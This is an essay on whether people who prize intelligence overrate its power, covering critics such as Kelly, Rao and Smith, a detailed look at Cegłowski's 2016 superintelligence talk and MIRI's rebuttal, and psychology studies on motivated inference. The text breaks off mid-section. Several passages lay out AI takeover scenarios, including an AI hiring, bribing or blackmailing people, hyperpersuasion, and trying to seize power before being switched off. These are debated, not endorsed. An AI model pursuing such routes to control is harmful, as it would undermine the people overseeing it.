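# The Claim That People Who Prize Intelligence Overrate Its Power

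## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Critics say that people who prize intelligence, or who owe their standing to it, tend to overrate what it can achieve. They conclude that these people's predictions about superintelligent AI deserve less belief than they get.

Some people expect a machine smarter than any human to cure every disease within a few years. Others expect it to take control of the world and perhaps kill everyone. Most of the people who make these predictions are programmers, mathematicians, philosophers and founders of technology companies. Critics who find both predictions far-fetched have often remarked that belief in the power of intelligence is popular among very intelligent people. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the best-known version of this criticism in a 2016 talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". Half of the criticism is older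 than his talk, and other writers have since stated all of it more precisely.

### What the words mean

"Intelligence" has no agreed definition, and much of the dispute comes from people using the word differently. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in a 1923 *New Republic* article on the new mental tests that "intelligence is what the tests test". The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected about seventy definitions from experts, no two of which quite agreed. Brock objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts.

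Arguments about AI mostly use three meanings of "intelligence". The narrowest, Boring's, is whatever IQ tests measure. The second is skill at solving abstract problems, which makes someone good at mathematics, chess or code. It overlaps with IQ, but a machine can have plenty of it without ever taking a test designed for people. The broadest is the ability to reach goals of any kind, which is close to Legg and Hutter's own definition. Someone who wins over a hostile committee shows this ability, but perhaps no great talent for abstract problems.

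Power is the ability to bring about what one wants in the world, including through other people. It seems nearly the same as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, which is how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defined intelligence in a conversation he recounts in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel could have defined intelligence as abstract problem-solving instead, but he notes that "the physicists are not running the world".

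A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields of thought, a meaning the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith says he hears the idea in almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco. He describes it as a machine becoming godlike almost immediately after it passes some threshold of ability.

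### From "smarter" to "more powerful"

The usual case for AI danger goes roughly as follows. Machines will become more intelligent than people. A more intelligent species gets its way over a less intelligent one, as humans do over gorillas. The machines may have goals that people don't share. So people may lose control of their own future, and might not survive. The argument moves from intelligence to power at the comparison with gorillas.

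Under the headline *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) wrote that "humanity's destiny is (mostly) out of our hands". The headline is about intelligence and the line under it is about control. A reader who infers the second from the first is assuming that greater intelligence brings control.

Whether the premise holds up depends on what "intelligent" means. If it means able to reach goals, the more intelligent party gets its way more or less by definition, and the hard part is showing that machines are becoming more intelligent in that sense, which includes reaching goals that other people oppose. If it means good at abstract problems, machines are clearly becoming more intelligent. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which had defeated mathematicians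 since the 1930s. But then the claim that intelligence brings power is a large empirical one that needs its own evidence. Someone who takes the mathematics as proof that machines are intelligent, and then reads "intelligent" as able to reach goals, has shown neither that machines are getting better at reaching goals nor that skill at abstract problems brings power.

Developers make AI systems smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks, such as coding, and Patel doubts that skill at those tasks correlates very closely with power. A reader who replied to him on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this missed the danger: a system trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with Trump's feel for people, and then run as thousands of cooperating copies. The reader may be right, but still concedes that a feel for people is a separate ability, which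 somebody would have to train into the system or which the system would have to pick up.

### Two claims and an inference

The charge against clever people has parts that need different kinds of evidence, and it helps to give them names.

The psychological claim is that people who prize intelligence, or owe their standing to it, rate its power higher than other people do. This is a comparison between groups, so a survey could in principle settle it. It leaves open which group is right. If mathematicians rate the power of intelligence higher than plumbers do, the mathematicians may be overrating it or the plumbers may be underrating it.

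The factual claim is that clever people overestimate what intelligence can achieve. Whether this is true depends on how much intelligence helps people succeed in science, politics, war or business, and on how far those results carry over to machines, not on whether clever people are vain.

The inference from these two claims is that such people's predictions about AI deserve less belief. Anyone who draws it is taking an outside view, which means judging a claim by what kind of claim it is and what kind of people hold it. Taking the inside view would mean examining the arguments for the claim.

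One can accept one part of the claim and reject another. Clever people might overrate how much differences in intelligence matter among humans and still be right about a machine far outside the human range. They might also be wrong about intelligence for reasons unrelated to being clever, in which case their critics would be right about intelligence but wrong about why clever people misjudge it. Few critics defend every part. Most focus on the factual claim and mention the psychology in passing, sometimes in a single sentence.

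### The charge from 2008 to 2026

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the error in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008, eight years before Cegłowski's talk. The post is about the Singularity, the moment when self-improving machines supposedly start to change the world beyond recognition. Kelly saw nothing in physics or in the mind that would rule out a machine smarter than people, and he thought one could well appear before 2045, but he wrote that "not much" would happen the next day.

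Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems, and objected that experiments take time no matter who is thinking. He quoted a scenario from the essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity* in which a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours more, and emails rush orders to laboratories. Two days later it receives the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine by FedEx. Kelly traced the mistake to the essay's remark that even humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it".

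Kelly was criticizing optimists. His main example was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he says he greatly admires. Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to 97, which would bring him to 2045, when a superintelligence could abolish death for him. So the charge applies to people who expect immortality from AI as much as to people who fear it, and a critic who used it only against the fearful would be using it selectively. Kelly later addressed the fearful too. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) begins with the question audiences asked him most often, whether AI will take everyone's jobs and drive humans extinct. He noted that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates thought it very likely could, and counted them among "the smartest people alive today".

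In the 2008 post, Kelly made the factual claim but did not suggest that believers overrate intelligence because they are intelligent. The only motive he hinted at was the wish to live long enough, and he briefly mentioned what he calls the Maes-Garreau effect, the habit among forecasters of predicting that a welcome invention will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

Kelly supplies the missing diagnosis in a later post, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, which reuses whole passages of the older one. The post is undated, but its number in the blog's sequence puts it after The Technium's *99 Additional Bits of Unsolicited Advice*, published on 19 April 2021. Kelly calls thinkism a fallacy often promoted by "smart guys who like to think". He says they credit their own success to their intelligence and conclude that more intelligence must bring more success in everything.

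Kelly also changed his terms in the later post, which is about IQ. He calls IQ "overrated especially as a means to solve problems" and says that solving problems also takes imagination, perseverance and intuition, along with data, experience and context. This is a fair objection to people who worship IQ scores. It is weaker against people who use "intelligence" to mean the ability to reach goals, because they already count imagination and perseverance as part of it. Against them, Kelly is left with the need for data and experience, which was his argument in 2008.

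Venkatesh Rao, a writer and consultant, stated the charge in its simplest form in a Twitter thread of 15 June 2021, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*. He was reacting to hearing "smartest people" and "artificial intelligence" mentioned together. Rao (2021) observes that the firmest believers in artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any kind of mental work, "also happen to be convinced they are the smartest people around". Near the end, he gives his essential point as "clever people overestimating the importance of cleverness in the grand scheme of things". Kelly's later post has no firm date, so it is hard to say whether Kelly or Rao made the point first.

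Rao's one piece of evidence for the factual claim is the sad or unimpressive lives of people with record-breaking IQs. He takes these lives to show diminishing returns to intelligence, meaning that each increase achieves less than the one before. This evidence is weak because people famous for an IQ score are, nearly by definition, people who did not become famous for something else. The sample therefore leaves out equally clever people who founded companies or won Nobel Prizes.

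In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis when ChatGPT was new to the public, Adam Elkus (2023) retells a scenario in which a bodiless AI takes over the world through bribery, blackmail and persuasion. He calls stories like it the work of "intellectuals enamored of intellect". He thinks smart people, especially those who enjoy convoluted thought experiments, are inclined to believe "that being smart grants — or ought to grant — them power over others". To argue that they overrate intelligence, he relies on friction, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the resistance that people and events offer to any plan. Elkus accepts that his objections do not decisively refute the scenarios, but he thinks they make the scenarios bad science fiction, because human vanity and unreason always help the machine and never hinder it.

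Kelly had asked his readers to imagine the day after a smarter-than-human AI arrived. By the summer of 2026, AI had become so good at abstract problems that the claim needed a different starting point. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026), who writes about the regulation of medicine, describes a dinner with a man who worked at an AI lab. He asked her, with something like pity, why she spent her time on clinical trials. She answered that regulation and slow trials would hold medicine back more than ever once AI had sped up the earlier research. He told her that AI would soon be hyperpersuasive, since it already beat professional debaters on some benchmarks.

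Teslo presents the exchange as a case of the smartest people in the room missing the obvious. But the man was aware of the political bottleneck and said he expected a machine to get past it through persuasion. That may wildly overestimate what persuasion can do, but it is a claim that someone could check, and his manner at dinner does not settle it. Teslo has since added a note saying that she attributes the attitude to a core group in San Francisco technology whose opinions carry disproportionate weight, not to most people there. This is a narrower psychological claim than "clever people overrate cleverness".

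Smith took up the theme in an essay on his newsletter, Noahpinion, published by late July 2026. An AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics, and Smith begins by conceding that humankind has built machines smarter than itself, which earlier skeptics would have disputed. Yet people still commute, scroll on their phones and collect a paycheck. He considers whether intelligence has diminishing returns, an idea he takes partly from the AI researcher François Chollet. In a footnote, he says he suspects that many intelligent people tacitly assume that the quality that set them apart from their peers is "the fundamental stuff of the Universe, the font of all value". He thinks this helps explain why so many people in the technology industry find it heretical to call intelligence one factor of production among many.

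The footnote is probably the most exact published statement of the psychological claim, but it offers no evidence. Smith promised to return to the claim, but his November essay on the intelligence explosion addresses a related question, whether people who worry about AI safety are having the right argument. He expects large gains from AI, partly because people can build as many copies of the machines as they like, and he does not use the footnote to play it down. He directs the accusation at humanity in general, which may be "arrogantly privileging" the mental tasks that humans happen to do well.

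Mukunda made a related charge in a newspaper column that September. In the headline, he accuses "the AI folks" of failing to understand intelligence. The column's main point is that learning has diminishing returns, so the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more. This is the factual claim again, and a person can believe it without any view on whether anyone is vain.

### Why clever people might get this wrong

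Critics who make the psychological claim tend to conflate several explanations that apply to different people and would show up differently in data.

The most common explanation is that people credit their success to their best trait and then apply the lesson to everything. Kelly says this in a sentence. Rao developed it at length in *Charismatic Epistemologies* (2021), which is about successful people in general and appeared six weeks after his thread on AI. He starts from the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what happens to people by their character and neglect their circumstances. Rao thinks this error does limited damage in most people. It does more when someone has strong evidence of being special, has had outsized success that the special trait plausibly contributed to, and has made correct predictions on that basis. If that person is also broadly curious, they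 carry the theory into fields where it has never worked. They come to treat the laws that explain their career as the laws of the universe, with "your account of your own success" as "Exhibit A".

Rao uses a thought experiment to explain why experience fails to correct such a belief. In it, a man credits his success to a green-dyed beard. He tests the idea by giving important speeches with the beard and without it. But by now he is famous, he has told the story of the beard many times, and his audiences have adapted to it, so the speeches with the beard go better. The test confirms a theory that was false when he started, because his success has changed the conditions of the experiment. Rao bases all this on several dozen people he has known, which is only enough to suggest a hypothesis. He also says that people with strength, cunning or beauty are tempted to overrate those traits in the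 same way. By that reasoning, a general or a film star with opinions about the future would be as suspect as a mathematician.

A different explanation is status. A reader who commented on Noahpinion took Smith's footnote to be about "the status interests behind worship of intelligence", and complained that Smith had overlooked the interests of those who own the machines. On this account, clever people have something to lose if everyone else decides that cleverness is ordinary, and they need not have misread their own lives to overrate it. But a superintelligence would lower the standing of human cleverness more than any rival theory of success could. Someone guarding the prestige of being clever therefore has a motive to call intelligence powerful and an equally good motive to deny that a machine could have it, so status alone does not predict which they will do.

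Wishful thinking is a third possible explanation. In *Why Smart People Value Truth More*, Hanania (2026) says that people want a world that rewards what they are good at. Academics want a society that values education, and athletes want one that admires athletic ability. Hanania is explaining why smart people care about truth, and his principle is about what people want. It can explain a mistaken belief about AI only if people also believe what they would like to be true. Elkus adds this step when he finds "disguised hopes" inside the fears, because the imagined machine rules by intellect alone and suffers hardly any of the indignities that nerds put up with in real life.

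Elkus's idea about hidden hopes fits badly with the idea that clever people generalize from their success. Only successful people can do that, whereas the wish that cleverness were rewarded should be strongest in people whose cleverness has gone unrewarded, such as those who came top of the class and now work for someone who didn't. Critics often hint at both explanations, sometimes about the same people. A survey could tell them apart by comparing people of equal ability. If Kelly and Rao are right, the more successful ones should have greater faith in intelligence, and if Elkus is right, the less successful ones should.

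Rao's thread on AI offers another explanation, that people imagine the machine in their own image. He compares this to a familiar kind of religious reasoning, in which people notice how well the earth suits human life, conclude that a God made it for them, and picture that God as an enlarged version of themselves. In the same way, people who flourish in a civilization that rewards cleverness imagine a godlike intellect above them, then worry that a machine will reach that level before they do. "Top dogs always fight imaginary gods," Rao writes. In a different civilization, some other group would be on top and would worry about some other god. Of all the explanations, this one most easily accounts for both the hope and the fear, since people can see the enlarged self as a future they might share or as a competitor. Schooling may also play a part, since years of high marks for analytical thinking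 could teach children that thinking is what moves the world, whatever they go on to achieve.

Two well-known essays from 2017 resemble this claim but argue something different. In the magazine *Aeon*, the philosopher Stephen Cave described how powerful men have claimed that their superior intelligence gave them the right to rule others, from Plato's philosopher-kings to colonial government and the eugenicists' use of mental tests. He argues that people raised on this idea will naturally expect a more intelligent machine to become their master, and he thinks the fear comes most easily to those whom the idea used to put in charge. Because his subject is who supposedly deserves to rule, a reader could accept both his history and his explanation of the fear whether they believe intelligence is enormously effective or feeble.

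The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in an essay for BuzzFeed News, came closer to Rao. Chiang argued that when technologists imagine a superintelligence that pursues a single goal regardless of the consequences, they are describing their own companies, which chase growth and crush competitors without asking whether they should. In his account, too, people project themselves onto the machine, but they project the conduct of their companies rather than their own intelligence. If Chiang is right, the weak premise in the case for AI danger is the one about the machine's goals, and a machine with quite different goals might still be as powerful as its makers fear.

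## What did Cegłowski's talk argue, and how was it answered?

Cegłowski, who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave his talk on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for people in his trade. He posted the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He began with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. Their calculation showed a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust it because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Cegłowski then turned to another possible runaway reaction, in which a machine reaches human intelligence and quickly passes it. Neither he nor the people he was criticizing had a similar calculation for that case.

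He attributes six premises to Bostrom:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary (if very complicated) arrangement of matter, which electronics could in principle imitate.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An electronic mind would work at the speed of electronics, in microseconds rather than hours.
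6. Whatever goals an AI had, it would want to improve itself.

Together these lead to an intelligence explosion, which stops only when the machine reaches some natural limit. Cegłowski illustrates this with a joke-telling robot that spends a weekend making itself funnier, after which humanity dies laughing. He admits that this is a caricature and says he wants to "vaccinate" his listeners against the argument.

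The six premises lead to a machine of enormous intelligence, but none of them is about power. Cegłowski mentions its power only when he describes the disaster, in which the machine understands human feelings so well that it can talk people into giving it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection. This step needs a seventh premise, that enough intelligence brings control over people who have good reason to resist. Cegłowski doesn't list that premise, but he spends much of the talk attacking it.

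Matthew Gray (2017) answered the talk in detail in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published on 13 January 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Gray praises Cegłowski for laying out Bostrom's case well but corrects the sixth premise. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement, where it is feasible, would be a useful step toward many goals, not that every AI would want it. Of the 22 arguments Gray counts in the talk, eleven take the inside view and deal with the substance. The rest take the outside view and deal mostly with the believers, whom Cegłowski compares to a cult. Six of the arguments on substance concern how much intelligence can achieve.

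### Definitions and cats

Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" can mean reasoning like a human, skill at designing AI, understanding people or predicting the future. He doubts that it is a quantity anyone could maximize. He suggests that human intelligence might be a compromise, and that anything much smarter might sink into despair or spend its time in contemplation. If he is right, there may be nothing for an intelligence explosion to increase. But a few minutes earlier, under the third premise, he had conceded that the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people, and had called this an empirical question, which it can be only if intelligence comes in amounts.

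Gray takes the complaint to be that Bostrom switches between two meanings of "intelligence", and says he knows of no place where Bostrom does this. He then argues the point without using the word. Good working memory and quick thinking help with almost every demanding mental task. Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines must have evolved for other purposes, so it is quite general. Such general abilities seem useful for strategy and invention, which in turn seem useful for winning conflicts.

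So the case doesn't depend on a vague word, and Cegłowski offers no evidence that greater intelligence brings despair. Gray's last step is less well supported. He points out that designing a rifle and aiming one are both cognitive tasks. That is true, but a rifle also requires a factory to make it and somebody willing to carry it. The comparison with mice also provides little evidence about what a mind would gain by going beyond the human range. Cegłowski's doubt about that gain remains unanswered, though he raised it as a doubt about definitions.

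Cegłowski's better-known examples involve cats. Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralyzed, could not have put an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Cegłowski says that an AI would start out in much the same position, on a server with no way to get what it wanted except by talking to people. Einstein was able-bodied and, according to Cegłowski, burly, but he would have had to use force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might have fought him off. If the examples are sound, a huge advantage in intelligence gives little control over a creature that refuses to cooperate. Cegłowski adds that if the gap were wide enough, a machine might be no more able to think like a human than people are to think like a cat.

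Gray answers that a body matters less than it seems, because an internet connection is enough to trade shares, send email, make phone calls, rent computers and employ people. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier "could hire someone on TaskRabbit", a website for odd jobs. Einstein, given time, could have trained the cat with rewards. People are easier to persuade than cats, since they routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. An AI could also pay or blackmail them.

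Readers of the technology forum Hacker News were blunter when the user thoughtpeddler (2026) posted the talk there on 1 June. One pointed out that cat owners get cats into carriers all the time, and that a person can do the same with a tiger by drugging its food. Another replied that zookeepers are cleverer than that, feeding the tiger inside the carrier for months and then shutting the door on the day of the move. Someone objected that all these methods are brute force, but that stretches the term to cover every use of intelligence except conversation.

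The cat examples fail as arguments about intelligence because Cegłowski compares thinking with grabbing and leaves out the tools that thinking has produced. But each method that works relies on something outside the owner's head. The tranquilizer comes from a drug industry, and the TaskRabbit worker expects to be paid and assumes that the job is innocent. Gray shows that a program could buy ordinary help, but not that it could talk people into acting against their own interests.

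### The emus

Cegłowski then moves from the example of one clever man to "groups of humans using all their wiles and technology". In his account of the emu war, the Australian army set out in the 1930s to massacre the birds, using motorized units with machine guns mounted on fast pickup trucks. The emus scattered, avoided pitched battles and won. He uses the story to argue that a superintelligence might similarly lose to people.

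The army in this case was three men, whom History Hit's *The Great Emu War* identifies as Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery, a sergeant and a gunner. They had two light machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The government had settled former soldiers on farms in Western Australia. National Geographic's *The bizarre story of when Australia went to war with emus* reports that a drought in 1932 drove nearly 20,000 emus onto the farmland, where they broke the fences and let in smaller pests.

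The shooting began on 2 November. Two days later the soldiers lay in wait for about a thousand birds and held their fire until they could hardly miss, but one of the guns jammed, according to Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops*. They also tried mounting a gun on a truck, but Australian Geographic's *Looking back* reports that the truck couldn't keep up with the emus, so Cegłowski has this point backward.

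By 8 November the party had fired about 2,500 rounds. A contemporary report in Scientific American's *The Great Emu War* puts the dead at 200, while Australian Geographic says between 50 and 200. The army recalled the men, sent them out again on 13 November, and within a month had reports of about 100 kills a week. Meredith eventually claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds, according to Modern Farmer's *We Fought the Emus (and the Emus Won)* (2014). That is exactly ten rounds per bird, which looks more like an estimate than a count, and four weeks at 100 kills a week, plus the earlier kills, comes to about 600. Even 986 is only one in twenty of the birds that had caused the trouble.

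Cegłowski ends the story there, with a joke that Australia has never recovered. But the farmers asked for military help again in 1934, 1943 and 1948. The government refused each time and left the killing to bounty hunters. IFLScience reports that farmers with rifles killed 57,034 emus in six months of 1934, nearly three times as many as had invaded the farms two years before. ArcGIS StoryMaps gives a second-hand figure of 284,700 killed under the bounties, but Discover Wildlife says the bounties had little effect on the size of the emu population. Long fences now keep the birds away from the wheat.

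The three men with two guns lost to the emus, but people eventually achieved their goal of protecting the wheat by other methods. This fits Gray's answer that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party." His own examples are pests. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Geneticists may soon be able to wipe out a species of mosquito by releasing males with a gene that makes them and their male descendants father only sons.

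One difficulty for Gray is that rats and mosquitoes are still here. A more serious one is that people, unlike emus, can discuss what went wrong after a battle. If a machine tried to seize power and failed, its opponents would study the attempt, close the gap it had used and probably try to switch it off. Both sides would learn from repeated encounters, and the machine would come out ahead only if it learned faster. The emu example still shows that a much cleverer side can lose its first attempt, particularly if it doesn't try very hard. Such a loss would matter more for a machine than it did for Australia, because the machine's opponents might switch it off, while the emus had no way to disable the army.

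### The roommate and the island

Cegłowski says that the smartest person he ever met was a roommate, and that "all he did was lie around and play World of Warcraft", an online game. If such people are typical, intelligence need not bring power, because intelligent beings may not want any. Cegłowski jokes that an AI might do little except use its "powers of hyperpersuasion to get us to bring it brownies." The joke concedes too much, because he had used the example of Hawking's cat to argue that we might never face a machine with such powers.

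Gray agrees that humans don't single-mindedly maximize anything, and he finds this encouraging because it suggests that engineers could build AI systems that pursue limited tasks. He doesn't expect them to do so by default, because companies profit from systems that solve more problems more quickly, not from ones that only play World of Warcraft. He also argues that maximization is easier to specify than laziness, since game theory, economics and AI all use mathematics that describes an agent maximizing something. The commercial argument is better, because developers do keep the systems that get work done and drop the ones that don't, while we can't infer how a trained system will behave from a convenient formula for an ideal agent.

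The roommate shows that a person needs drive as well as brains. But he is only one person, and as evidence of how often clever people lack drive, his case has the same weakness as the record-breaking IQs that Rao cites. A reader in thoughtpeddler's thread replied that other smart humans have overthrown the Czar and landed rockets. The argument is reassuring about machines only if nearly all of them would be idle, including those whose makers had trained them not to be.

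Cegłowski's best argument comes from *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways. One of them, the Professor, is brilliant and makes a radio out of coconuts, yet the group can't build a boat. Cegłowski thinks that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded too, would need centuries to make a microchip. He says people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when it is spread across a whole civilization and its culture. If so, the comparison between humans and gorillas is misleading. A lone human in the forest has no great advantage over a gorilla. Humans control the gorillas' future because there are billions of humans, with a long history of writing things down and making tools.

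Gray thinks the argument "seems reversed", because digital minds could combine far better than human ones. He imagines a server farm with "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is a thin computer that slots into a rack), so a single rack would hold several villages of Einsteins. When one learned something, the rest could have it almost immediately. Adding hardware would add Einsteins without any hiring or schooling, and all of them would start with humanity's accumulated knowledge.

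Gray's reply deals well with the idea that an AI would be a solitary genius. But he accepts Cegłowski's main point, that great power comes from many minds and a store of shared knowledge, and imagines a machine that has both. He also leaves out much of what the castaways lack. Intel's designers would have one another on the island and would remember how chips work, but they would have no mines, chemical plants or machine tools, and none of the many thousands of people who run them. A rack of Einsteins would lack these too, though unlike the castaways it would be connected to a world that has them. The argument therefore shows that such a machine would depend, at least at first, on people continuing to sell it things and keep the power on, but not that it would be harmless.

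MIRI met a similar objection that December, when Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) answers that this is a good description of humans as a chimpanzee would see them, and that the civilization of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the standpoint of 1517. The chimpanzee is a fair example, but the comparison with 1517 supports Cegłowski, because people then had much the same brains as people in 2017 and what changed was five centuries of accumulated knowledge, equipment and institutions.

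In his reply, Gray lists five propositions and says he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he, Gray, stopped believing any one of them. One is that, other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power. Cegłowski could accept this without giving up much, because other things were not equal in his examples. The roommate had no ambition, and the castaways had no industry. Another of the five, which is harder to accept, is that more computational ability can feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. On whether computational ability leads to power, the two men differ mainly over how much the "other things" matter, and neither had any measurements.

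### Ten years later

Hacker News readers wrote 580 comments on the talk in December 2016 and another 248 in November 2018. The talk circulated again in June 2026, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* summarized it approvingly a day after the new thread began. By then, several of Cegłowski's remarks about the state of AI were badly out of date.

Cegłowski's worst argument is the one from "actual AI". He said that AI was succeeding because researchers trained fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and that the results couldn't be tweaked "short of retraining on even more data." He took this as evidence against runaway self-improvement, which needs something the machine can keep improving. A reader in thoughtpeddler's thread wrote that this "didn't age well."

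His description of the method has held up quite well, since today's language models also came from enormous quantities of data. But developers improved much more than the quantity of data. Programs learned Go by playing against themselves, and in 2017 MIRI pointed to how quickly they had improved without anything resembling a machine that rewrites itself. According to figures another reader quoted, training the language model GPT-2 cost $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in 2026. Cheaper computing explains part of this nearly 600-fold fall, and better methods explain much of the rest. AI systems now also help develop their successors, though people still direct the work.

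Cegłowski also underestimated how far the simple recipe would go. He treated dependence on data as a reason to think machines wouldn't soon become dangerously intelligent, but systems built largely this way have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. As someone in the same thread remarked, getting there takes only "a ridiculous amount of money," not self-improvement.

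Cegłowski also expected an AI to need a childhood. It would have to learn from the world and from people at human speed, and its makers might have to look after it for decades. Gray replied at the time that a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years has 100,000 consultations. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on a year of its data would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of medical experience. That figure is generous, because a patient's record leaves out much of what a doctor notices in the room. But Gray was right about the speed, since developers now train a model in months and can then copy it as often as they like.

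The picture of a machine that sits on a server and can only talk is also out of date. Readers in 2026 worried about AI agents ordering dangerous ingredients from websites, which is close to what Gray had described.

Some of the fears Cegłowski mocked have dated just as badly. One was that an AI would take every request as literally as a genie in a folk tale. A reader in thoughtpeddler's thread observed that current models are generally good at understanding what people mean and often bad at carrying it out, which is roughly the opposite problem. Another reader admired Cegłowski's warning that the political scheming of people like Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI, would provoke a backlash.

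### What Cegłowski never quite said

Cegłowski says in the talk that intelligence achieves less than the believers think. He also says unflattering things about the believers, but he never attributes their mistake to pride in being clever. People still usually trace to the talk the charge that clever people overrate intelligence because their own standing rests on it.

Cegłowski calls many believers in AI risk "freakishly smart" and wonders whether something about such minds leaves them "vulnerable to religious conversion about AI risk" and also makes them unusually persuasive. He ends by hoping he has shown his audience "the dangers of being too smart." The weakness he has in mind is for long chains of abstract reasoning, in a subject that he thinks nobody can yet test by experiment. Someone with this weakness could fall for any elaborate theory, including one in which intelligence plays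 no special part. Cegłowski could therefore be right about the weakness even if clever people judged the power of intelligence accurately.

He also says that believers imagine the machine in their own likeness. He compares them to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard with flashlights, who "project their own shadows on the sides of the tent" and think they see a monster, when it is "a distorted image of themselves". Rao later wrote something very similar about imaginary gods, but Cegłowski is talking about the conduct of people in Silicon Valley who strategize, manipulate others and collect power the way they imagine a superintelligence would. He thinks the fantasy and the behavior reinforce each other.

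Cegłowski comes closest to claiming that people who prize intelligence overrate its power when he quotes Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab. Ito says the young men building AI are more comfortable with computers than with people and "think machines will just figure it all out for us." He is attributing an inflated view of what intelligence can do to a particular kind of clever person, but he hints that they hold it because they want to be spared the mess of politics and society. In another passage, Cegłowski mocks the idea that a few lone heroes will save the world through "technology and clever thinking", and blames it on religious conviction.

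Gray was looking for every argument he could answer, but his list of 22 does not include the claim that clever people overvalue cleverness to protect their standing. Boing Boing's June 2026 summary also omits it, picking out instead the points about the cat, religion and long chains of reasoning.

Readers began adding motives within two months. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow recommended the talk in Boing Boing (2016) and gave his own account of why such predictions appeal. He wrote that it's nice to think progress has outrun human understanding, when perhaps you are just becoming irrelevant to a field you "once dominated". It's also nice to think your privilege serves a better future for everyone. These motives are about status and self-interest, but they explain a faith in progress, and a person could have them without being especially clever. One of the readers in 2026 gave a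 different explanation, that "smart-dumb" people use their high IQs to rationalize absurd beliefs. This adds detail to Cegłowski's point about conversion, but it doesn't address how such people rate intelligence either.

In a June 2021 thread, Rao stated the charge that the talk leaves unstated, and saw "anthropic narcissism" in the smartest people's worry about superintelligence. Anyone who already knows Rao's thread or Smith's footnote can easily read the whole charge into the talk. The title encourages this reading, since an idea that eats smart people sounds like one that flatters them.

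The general observation appeared in Habitat Chronicles' *Smart people can rationalize anything* (2006), a blog post about working at a company called Electric Communities, nearly ten years before Cegłowski's talk and almost two years before Kelly's post on thinkism. The writer, who had enjoyed working with an unusual number of very smart colleagues, remarks that smart people "systematically overestimate the value of being smart." The writer grants that being smart is really valuable, but complains that smart people give it too much weight compared with virtues such as consistency and focus. The evidence is one person's experience, and the complaint concerns colleagues rather than machines. But it is more definite than anything in the talk, because the writer specifies what smart people overrate and what they underrate by comparison, and psychologists can measure how people weigh one trait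 against another.

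## Do people overrate the traits they are proud of?

When psychologists ask people which traits lead to success, people tend to name traits they see in themselves. Most of this research concerns marriages, careers and leadership. Surveys about intelligence give less support to the claim that people who prize it overrate its power, because many people seem to underrate it.

### Marriages, therapists and word puzzles

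In *Motivated Inference* (1987), the psychologist Ziva Kunda asked people how far a married person's attributes explained the success of the marriage. The attributes included being the youngest child, having a mother with a job and having a dependent personality. People gave more credit to the attributes they shared with the married person than to the ones they lacked. For example, youngest children were more likely than other people to think that being the youngest helps a marriage.

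Kunda also asked students to explain why someone had succeeded or failed at professional school. Only the students who hoped to go themselves favored their own attributes in the explanation. Kunda concluded that people who care about an outcome search their memories for reasons to expect it, and that they do so at the moment they are asked.

Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) pointed out a simpler explanation in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*. Students who plan to go to law school may just be better students, and a good student can reasonably take themselves as a model of one, without vanity. Kunda had conceded that this was still possible. To rule it out, Dunning and colleagues ran three experiments at Cornell University in which they randomly assigned who had a reason to flatter themselves.

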